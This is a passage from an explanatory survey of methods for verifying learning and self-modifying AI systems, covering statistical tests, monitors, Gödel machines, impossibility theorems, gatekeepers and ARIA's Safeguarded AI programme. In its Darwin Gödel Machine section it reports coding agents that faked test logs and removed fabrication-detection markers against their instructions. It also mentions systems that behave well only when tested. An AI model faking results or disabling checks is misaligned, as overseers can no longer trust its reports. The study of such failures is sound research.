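A 5% chance of error applies to one test. If a learner proposes 20 updates that are all slightly harmful, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the designers can allow each of the 20 tests a risk of 0.25%, much as an adaptive shield divides its safety budget. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 30,000 trials per test. For 1,000 tests, it requires about 50,000 trials each, or 50 million in total. If returns lie between 0 and 1, at most 100 of the 1,000 updates can each bring a gain of 0.01.

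Reusing the test data is riskier. If a learner tries 100 worthless candidates on the same data and keeps the one with the best score, that score probably reflects luck. The designers must either collect new data or count all 100 candidates as separate tests.

No correction of this kind accounts for a changing environment. The test is valid only if future trials resemble past ones. Suppose the gain from a new policy shrinks steadily by 0.001 every 1,000 trials. By the end of a 15,000-trial test, the gain is about 0.0075 lower than its average during the test, so most of a measured gain of 0.01 has gone. Using only recent data reduces this error but widens the confidence margin. No test on a patient's past data can show that the patient will start exercising next month and need less insulin.

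Monotone improvement also compares two policies in the same environment. If a road freezes, a car's new policy may be better on ice than its old one and still earn less reward than the old one did before the freeze.

### Monitoring whether learning progresses

Proofs and tests depend on assumptions that may later fail, so engineers can also check progress while the system learns. Tommaso Mannucci and Julio de Oliveira Filho describe three monitors for this in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their example is a fictional police department that assigns a patrol car to one of three areas in each of six hourly shifts. There are 18 states, one for each combination of hour and car location.

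The *quality of learning* monitor checks whether the learner has collected enough data about its environment. It estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from recorded steps, then calculates how much limited data could distort the value of each state. In the example, the estimated bias must be below 5% of the value and the standard deviation below 2%. The monitor returns an inconclusive result until the learner has tried every action in every state at least once.

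A learner's estimate of its policy's value may be accurate even if the policy is poor. Another monitor therefore estimates the *distance to the optimal policy*. It uses 5% of the data to find the best policy it can and the rest to evaluate that policy. It then computes a 95% confidence range for the current policy's value as a fraction of the best policy's value. In the example, the lower end of this range must be at least 50% and the upper end at least 70% in every state. But the monitor finds this "best" policy from limited data, so the true optimum may be better.

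The *time to learn* monitor predicts how many steps the learner needs to evaluate a new policy. If each full update of the table multiplies the remaining change by $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is now the step size, the number of updates needed can be calculated from the initial error and the required precision. The monitor multiplies that number by the average time between visits to the rarest relevant state-action pair. For one patrol schedule, with $\alpha=0.75$ and $\gamma=0.5$, it predicted 62 steps, and the learner needed about 30.

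The prediction is much less encouraging for long horizons. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and the same rewards and precision, the formula gives about 8,700 updates, or 8.7 million steps if the rarest pair comes up once in 1,000 steps. The prediction also relies on a rough assumption that visiting every state equally often is as good as updating the whole table at once.

No finite run can disprove a claim that a system will eventually make progress if the claim sets no deadline, so these monitors check thresholds instead. They work for small tabular problems in which the environment does not change. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

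For language models, Li, Liu and colleagues recommend a simpler check, which is to measure the share of responses that pass their trust-region test and keep it above 70%. A low share shows that the theorem's assumption is false, but the check can't prove that it's true. A model can also pass the test on every response and still fail to improve, so developers have to measure its performance on new problems.

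## Programs that rewrite themselves

An algorithm such as PPO changes a policy but not its own code. A program that can edit its own code could also change how it learns and how it checks its changes. A proof about the original code stops applying after the first edit unless it covers every edit the program might make. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that makes an edit only after proving that the edit is worthwhile. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for learning systems, and researchers who build self-improving systems mostly rely on tests instead.

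### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. Both run on the same computer, and the searcher's axioms describe that computer and all the software on it. The machine works as follows:

1. The problem solver interacts with the environment and collects rewards.
2. Meanwhile, the searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. The longer such a program is, the smaller its share of the computing time. It can also propose new code for any part of the machine.
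3. A built-in instruction checks whether the last line of a proof is a *target theorem*, which has the form

$$u(\text{switch to the new code at time }t)\;>\;u(\text{keep the present code at time }t)$$

4. If it is, the machine switches to the new code at time $t$. The new code may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Here $u$ is usually the expected total reward from time $t$ until the end of the machine's life. Proofs can use experience as well as axioms, because another instruction turns the current contents of the memory into a theorem.

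Schmidhuber proved that any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The machine continues searching if it keeps its present code, so the right side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose the present code would earn 100 if it never changed, and a rewrite would earn 110. If the searcher will probably soon find a rewrite worth 130, waiting may be worth 125. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, so the machine keeps searching.

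The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one. If the best strategy is to press one lever forever as fast as possible, the machine may delete its own proof searcher.

### What the optimality theorem presupposes

The theorem assumes that someone has written the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. The axioms must describe how each instruction changes the memory, what resources computation and actions use, which probability distributions might govern the environment, and what software the machine starts with.

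Consistent axioms can still be false. The machine could correctly derive, from the axiom that a car brakes at 5 m/s², that braking later saves time, then rewrite its controller and crash on a wet road, where the car brakes less sharply. Axioms that assume less are safer, as with any environment model, but they let the machine prove fewer rewrites useful.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve, since a machine that never finds a proof keeps its initial problem solver forever. Some useful rewrites have no proof from the given axioms, and others have proofs that are too hard to find. Schmidhuber proved that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would take alone. But a program of 100 bits gets only about $2^{-100}$ of the time, so the constant is about $10^{30}$. The machine could switch to a faster searcher, but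 it would first have to use the slow one to prove that the switch is worthwhile.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found a logical problem with programs that approve their successors by proof. Suppose program A takes an action only after proving from axioms $T$ that the action is safe. It could build program B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. A can't check B's actions in advance, because B will find proofs that A has not found. The obvious argument for building B is that B acts only if $T$ proves the action safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true, so B's actions are safe.

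A has to make this argument within $T$. If $\Box\varphi$ stands for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", then $T$ must prove

$$\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this implication only for statements $\varphi$ that it already proves. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

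1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$.
2. Add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves "not $\Box\varphi$", which means that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$.
3. If $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, then adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ therefore does lead to a contradiction, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

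If $T$ proved the implication for every statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A can therefore justify building B only if it has already proved that each action B might take is safe, in which case it has little need for B. The same problem can arise in a Gödel machine when a rewrite is useful only because the new code will make further rewrites.

The obstacle doesn't make B dangerous. If everything $T$ proves is true, B's actions are safe, but A can't prove that from $T$.

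One workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_1$ consist of $T_0$ and the axiom that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. A program that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, but after five generations no weaker theory is left. In a more elaborate version, all generations share one theory that contains an unspecified number $\kappa$. Each program proves only that its plan stays safe for $\kappa$ more steps, and relies on its successor to stay safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded such constructions as only a partial solution.

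Another option is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't prove that such agents would approve similar successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance a policy for all possible observations.

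### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) sets a more general limit. It applies to what programs do, not to how they are written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

Suppose the property is that a program never opens a certain safe. From any program, we can build a new one that first runs the original with no outside effect, then opens the safe if the original stops. The new program leaves the safe closed exactly when the original runs forever. An algorithm that recognised all programs that leave the safe closed would therefore also determine which programs run forever, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

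The theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, especially one written with a proof in mind. A program that contains no instruction for opening the safe is easy to verify. The drug-dosing device that Daggitt and colleagues verified is a less trivial example. A verifier can also cover a large class of programs if it is allowed to answer "unknown" for the rest.

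Three papers from 2026 derive limits on AI safety from results of this kind. Two of them draw conclusions that their theorems don't support.

### Will the next version still be safe?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, studies a fixed rule $\Phi$ that turns each program into its next version. If $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never produces output counts as unsafe both before and after the change, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether $\Phi$ preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

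The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita wrongly concludes from it that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next rewrite. In a counterexample from the paper itself, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and $\Phi$ deletes all answers except the one for input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe at the next step, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. No algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe in this example, but the conclusion assumes that its safety is known.

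Gumbau Mezquita also infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent safety certificate. A shielded learner is a counterexample, because its safety proof remains valid after every update that doesn't change the shield. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the designers restrict the permitted changes, though the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't show how much it would lose.

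Another argument in the paper is that having one AI system supervise another doesn't help. A weaker supervisor sees only part of the system's behaviour, and an equally capable one needs its own supervisor. The theorem about weak supervisors assumes that they observe the system's outputs for a finite number of inputs, so a system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. This limit applies to testing but not to proof checkers. Reluplex covers infinitely many inputs by analysing a network's weights, and Lean's checker is far simpler than the AI systems that write proofs for it.

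### Complex cases that are easy to check

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers single decisions instead of whole programs. A case $x$ consists of an input, the system's output and a policy that the output should obey. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits.

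Hasan proves that for every sound verifier and every large enough $n$, there is no case for which the verifier can prove

$$x\text{ complies with the policy, and }K(x)>n$$

Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print its $x$. For $n$ equal to a million, the program would need only about 20 bits to store $n$, plus a fixed number for the search. The total would be much less than a million bits, so the complexity of $x$ couldn't exceed a million.

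Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only that $x$ complies, not that $x$ is complex. Suppose the policy limits a car's speed to 100 km/h, the input is an image made of a million random bits, and the chosen speed is 50 km/h. This case is extremely complex, but the verifier only has to check that 50 is less than 100. The same is true of any policy that a program can check by calculation, such as the braking condition.

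Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision. This can be useful, but a fixed program would have to check those proofs. If the conclusion were correct, it would apply to that program too.

### Safe programs that a gatekeeper has to miss

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, states the scope of a similar result more carefully. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper runs only those for which a computer can check evidence that they will never open the safe. The gatekeeper's rulebook is *sound* if it approves no unsafe program. Pérez-Acle proved that every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs, and constructed one of them for any given rulebook:

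1. Search for evidence that this rulebook approves the present program.
2. If the search succeeds, open the safe.

A program can be written to search for evidence that a checker approves it as never opening a safe, and to open the safe if it finds that evidence. A sound checker never approves this program, because approval would lead the program to open the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the safe stays closed. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, needing fewer than 950 extra characters for each of four simple checkers.

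Missing this program matters very little, because it has no visible effect and it is easy to approve a program that does nothing. More generally, a rulebook can cover every safe behaviour even though it can't cover every safe program. Any program can be given a guard that stops it just before it opens the safe. The guarded version is safe by construction, and if the original was safe, the guard never acts and the behaviour is the same. A shield works this way, provided it can recognise a dangerous action in time, which is easy for a single computer instruction and much harder for physical harm.

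Guards don't help with a progress property such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A sound rulebook for such a property also rejects every program with certain behaviours, even though those behaviours satisfy the property. Suppose someone lists all the approved programs and writes a new program that answers request number $n$ by running the $n$th approved program on that request and adding 1 to the result. The new program always answers because every approved program does, but its answer to request $n$ differs from the $n$th program's, so no approved program behaves the same way.

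If the question is what a program does before a deadline, a checker can always answer it by running the program until then. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. If it were, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Such cases are rare among random programs. In an experiment with 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status was known, running each one for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. The experiment doesn't show how common such cases are among programs written by an AI system that is trying to get past the gatekeeper, because those programs wouldn't be random.

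Some existing systems already tolerate this kind of incompleteness. The Linux kernel, for example, runs small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe, so it rejects some programs that are in fact safe. In *proof-carrying code*, each program comes with a proof of its safety, which the recipient only has to check.

### A language that accepts only proved changes

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies proof-carrying code to an interpreter for a small programming language. Programs in that language can change the interpreter while they run. Each change must come with a proof that the new interpreter is a *conservative extension* of the original, which roughly means that it may add features but must not change the results of existing programs. Lean checks the proof before the change takes effect.

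In the original language, the expression (2 3 4) is meaningless because 2 isn't a function. One accepted change makes a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers that follow it, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists.

A person, a search program or a language model can propose changes, and nobody has to trust the proposer. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only through a similar check one level up. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise when Lean checks a single change, because the proof is about that change and not about everything Lean might ever prove.

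The property Amin chose is unusually easy to state. Verifying a learning system would require stating precisely what each rewrite must preserve. A conservative extension is also not guaranteed to improve the system.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

For changes to learning systems, researchers have mostly replaced proof with experiment. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues test coding agents that edit their own Python code while the language model behind them stays frozen. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has it propose a change to itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower, because a weaker agent may lead to a better one later.

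The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. The agents had added better editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions, among other changes.

One agent faked a log of successful software tests that it had never run. The researchers then rewarded agents for avoiding such fabrications, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them, which its instructions forbade. A high score therefore didn't show that the agent had stopped fabricating. Zhang, Hu and colleagues are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but they warn that larger versions could be.

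### A risk budget for self-modification

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require statistical evidence for each change. Their method, SGM, works with any source of proposals:

1. Choose a candidate, and fix both it and the current version.
2. Reserve part of a total risk budget $\delta$ for the test. The $k$th test may get $\alpha_k=\delta/[k(k+1)]$. With a budget of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and all later tests together get the remaining 1.25%.
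3. Compare the two versions on new data. Adopt the candidate only if the chance of such a good result from a change that brings no improvement is at most $\alpha_k$.

If each test is valid, the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most $\delta$, however many changes the system tries. If the performance measure also stays fixed, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that performance never falls. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system finds any improvements or that it avoids rare disasters.

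SGM is not allowed to change the test data, the record of the risk budget or the program that runs the tests. This rule would have blocked the agent that removed the detector's markers, but it also prevents SGM from improving its own verifier, which a Gödel machine could do.

In one experiment, the system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program. When it adopted changes after only a quick check, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that did not improve the program. With SGM, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the system needed nearly nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed each test a 5% risk of error also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations than SGM. In simulations with artificial data, SGM made fewer errors than the simpler rule but performed worse at the end. Almost all the errors it avoided were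 changes with no effect, which do no direct harm.

Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on an image classifier. The first proposal, further training at a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and SGM adopted it. The second proposal seemed to gain 0.4 points on the data used to select it but lost 0.02 points in the confirmation test, so SGM kept the old version. Two decisions are far too few to estimate an error rate. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues downgraded several earlier results to exploratory observations. One reported gain of 5.5 points fell to 1.5 points in a properly matched comparison.

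Wu and colleagues describe two successors from 2026. In SEA, Sengupta combines a fixed risk budget with a more complete agent but does not prove that the combination is safe. In *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, Cai and colleagues derive guarantees for a limited number of updates and distinguish a shortage of good proposals from a shortage of evidence for them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (November 2026) cites SGM and some of the same statistical methods.

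### How long a system can keep improving

A gate that rejects everything is perfectly safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore sets two requirements. If $\delta_n$ is the probability of accepting a harmful change at step $n$ and $p_n$ the probability of accepting a beneficial one, then

$$\sum_n\delta_n<\infty,\qquad\sum_n p_n=\infty$$

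The first condition leaves a chance that the system never accepts a harmful change, and the second lets it keep accepting improvements. The paper proves that some gates can't satisfy both conditions and that others can.

Wu and colleagues give a simple case in which limiting the total risk of accepting useless changes also limits how many improvements a system can accept. Suppose each test uses so little data that no result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. If test $k$ accepts a useless change with probability at most $\alpha_k$, it accepts a real improvement with probability at most $1{,}000\,\alpha_k$. If the $\alpha_k$ add up to 5%, the system will accept at most 50 changes on average, however long it runs and even if every proposal is an improvement.

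More data per test can remove this limit. Suppose performance lies between 0 and 1, and the system should have a 90% chance of accepting a change that improves performance by 0.05. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one standard test, about 9,500 comparisons are enough for the first test, 20,000 for the hundredth and 40,000 for the millionth. But performance can rise by 0.05 at most 20 times, so to keep improving, the system has to detect ever smaller gains, which takes many more comparisons. Making room for larger gains requires a new, harder measure, but the guarantee that performance never falls holds only while the measure stays the same.

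## General-purpose AI models

Unlike a collision-avoidance network, which has a few inputs and one task, a language model accepts any text, and people use it to write software, ask for medical advice or control a web browser. There is therefore no single property to prove about such a model and no single environment to assume.

Some researchers propose leaving the model unverified and proving that its output is safe for one task. Others try to prove properties of the model's behaviour from its weights, which has worked only for very small models.

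### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of proposals that they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Their co-authors include Seshia and Russell, who had earlier made the case for verifying whole AI systems. Besides the AI, a guaranteed safe system has these components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It should cover every effect that matters for safety, and where it is uncertain it should allow for more than will really happen.
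- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally the public helps to decide how much risk to accept.
- The *verifier* produces evidence that the AI satisfies the specification, provided that the world model is right. Anyone can check this evidence.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier must approve each output before it takes effect. A shield works in the same way for single actions, but a verifier could also approve a whole plan, a computer program or the design of a molecule.

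The best result would be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The definition also allows an estimate that approaches a correct bound as computing time grows, but like a convergence theorem, this guarantees nothing after any particular amount of time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

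| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few safety properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | Proven bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

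They argue that testing is not enough for dangerous systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Test results can also go out of date, for instance if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

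### A guarantee for an electricity grid

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Keeping them balanced cost £7 billion in Britain in 2022/3, according to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024). Today's automatic systems follow fixed rules, such as switching on backup power when the voltage drops. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* suggests that an AI controller could combine weather, demand and battery data to detect problems earlier.

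An invented, very simplified example shows how a guarantee for such a controller might arise. British grids run at 50 Hz. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Let $x$ be the deviation from 50 Hz, $u$ the battery power in gigawatts (GW), which a neural network sets, and $d$ the surplus or shortfall from everything else.

1. Engineers write the world model. Each second, the frequency changes according to

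$$x'=x+0.1\,(u+d)$$

They also estimate that there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that $d$ ever reaches 3 GW in either direction.

2. The operator and the regulator agree on the specification. The frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz of its target, and the chance of a violation must be below 1 in 1,000 per year.

3. A solver for neural networks proves a component property: whenever $|x|<0.5$, the network's order satisfies $|x+0.1u|\le0.2$.

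4. The verifier combines these. If $|d|<3$, the next deviation is less than $0.2+0.3=0.5$, so by induction the frequency stays within its limits. A violation requires a larger imbalance, so its probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per year, which meets the specification.

5. While the system runs, a monitor works out $d$ from the measured frequency. If $d$ reaches 3 GW, a conventional backup controller takes over.

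The world model leaves out how much energy the batteries hold. On a cold, still evening they might run empty, and the network's order for 3 GW would then have no effect. The proof would still be correct. To cover this case, the engineers would have to add the batteries' charge to the model and prove that the controller always keeps enough in reserve.

A real grid also has far more than one variable. *Power System CBFs* (2026) reports that researchers have verified a standard 30-node test network by reachability analysis without simplifying its model, and describes the method as feasible for moderately sized grids. Neural controllers make the problem harder. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) reports that no earlier neural controllers were known for large interconnected systems whose parts provably cooperate to keep the whole safe and stable.

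Nobody could find a barrier function by hand for a system of this size, so engineers would have to train a neural network as the certificate and check it with a solver. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) also uses this approach to generate controllers. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that the cycle of training and checking may time out. Its method makes the problem smaller by checking the certificate while the system runs, and only for states the system may reach soon.

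### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. An advanced AI system would produce a controller or a plan, and a "gatekeeper" would allow its use only with a proof of safety. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

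The programme would build software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on ten teams for applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, and then £8.4 million on a second phase.

Much of this plan changed within two years. ARIA (2025) invited applications for the machine-learning work until 1 October 2025, but then cancelled the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had exceeded expectations. He said that commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to fund, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants.

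ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems, such as grids, and chose cybersecurity instead. The original applications were meant to show a much safer way than a general chatbot to give people access to powerful AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper protects only those who use it, so it offers little protection against someone who can get the same model without one.

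Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, initially by having AI agents write secure software with machine-checked proofs. The £18 million went to the tools for this. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled through dedicated wires.

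There is good evidence that verified software can resist attacks. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, attackers had a long time to try to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The verified components, among them the seL4 kernel, withstood the attacks. The main obstacle was the effort such proofs required, which ARIA hopes AI will reduce.

ARIA's first call for cybersecurity proposals closed in July 2026. In early December ARIA had not yet announced the winners, but it was already accepting further proposals. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the teams will build software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

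The results for physical systems are preliminary. A project on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising applications. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators don't use reinforcement learning for this because it has no safety guarantees. The project's outputs in 2026 are a learning method that accounts for network limits and uncertainty, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use. Neither project's description mentions a safety proof.

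ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that by September 2026 some theoretical projects had ended, including one by Kosoy, who proposed delegative reinforcement learning. Other projects continued, such as Abate's on certifying AI agents and one on verified machine learning led by Komendantskaya, a co-author of the drug-dosing proof. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

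Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticises such proposals in detail. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world can't be obtained for the dangers people worry about most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would have to predict its effects in every human body it might enter. Nobody has a good enough model of the body, and even a perfect model would need data about each body that nobody can collect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the laws of physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells.

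They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe for $n$ steps in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The guarantee then becomes weaker when the model is less reliable, as it should. But a strong guarantee over a long period requires a very reliable model. If the grid model's chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong in any second is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 1 in 3 billion.

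They also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier must exclude every way an action could cause harm. The AI's knowledge may also be spread over billions of weights in a form that no expert can audit.

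Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, though writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible, and that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest describing a set of things that people might do and proving safety for all of them. This works well when only a simple total matters. The grid controller doesn't need to know why people switch on their kettles, because the number of kettles limits the demand. But if a chatbot gives advice, the verifier would reject nearly every answer, because almost any advice could lead to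 harm if the reader might do anything with it. A loose model of city traffic similarly leaves no safe action for a car.

### Can anyone define harm?

Suppose the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether a dose of a painkiller is harmful depends on the reader's weight, other medicines and intentions. People also disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints. But a powerful AI system may find harmful answers that still score well on this measure, as with learned rewards.

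*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes further difficulties. The same laboratory instructions can be used for medicine or for a weapon. A user can also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, so a specification that approves every step could permit the whole task. The statement calls disagreement between people about how AI should behave a "fundamentally unsolvable problem", although institutions such as voting can manage it.

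Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI systems will help write better specifications by finding cases where two candidates differ. They also point to tasks with simple specifications. For example, a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain pathogens, and a computer could provably reject every login without the right credentials.

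These examples are convincing, but they protect against particular dangers and don't make a general-purpose model safe. Someone also has to compile the synthesiser's list of pathogens, and it won't include one that nobody has thought of. Human judges can evaluate a chatbot without a formal definition of harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't consider the result a guarantee.

### Does the proof cover the machine in use?

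A proof can be about the right program and the right specification and still not describe the installed machine. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not model. Dickson points out that somebody therefore has to keep inspecting a physical system to check a guarantee about it, whereas anyone can check a mathematical theorem at a desk. Ammann also recognises that people who receive a proof need a reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

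Dalrymple and colleagues propose several precautions. Sensors and chips could come with their own proofs and erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. A monitor could compare the world model with what actually happens and switch to a trusted backup when the two differ. The operator could approve the AI for only a limited period, such as a day, and require new verification before it continues. A shorter period makes the proof easier and leaves less time for conditions to change.

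These measures help if the backup is safe and an alarm comes in time. The conventional grid controller could take over within a second, but after an imbalance of more than 3 GW the frequency may already be outside its limits. If an AI system designed a drug, evidence that the world model was wrong may arrive years after patients took the drug.

### Compact proofs about small transformers

Researchers can try to prove something about what a trained model computes, instead of modelling the world. The simplest way is to run the model on every possible input, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{4,699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to run. A proof therefore has to cover many inputs at once.

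In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened such proofs by first working out how the model does its task. To do this, they used mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that a network has learned. They trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

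In a transformer, *attention* determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. These models had learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, and to copy what they attended to. If the input contains 50 and 45, the 50 gets almost 500 times as much attention as the 45, so the output is 50.

This explanation suggests a shorter proof. The contributions of the numbers add up, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each combination, it assumes the least favourable order. There are fewer than $64^3 = 262{,}144$ such combinations. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check fewer cases.

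| Proof | Calculations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| A similar proof with a cruder limit on what the explanation omits | 2 million | 0.0003% |

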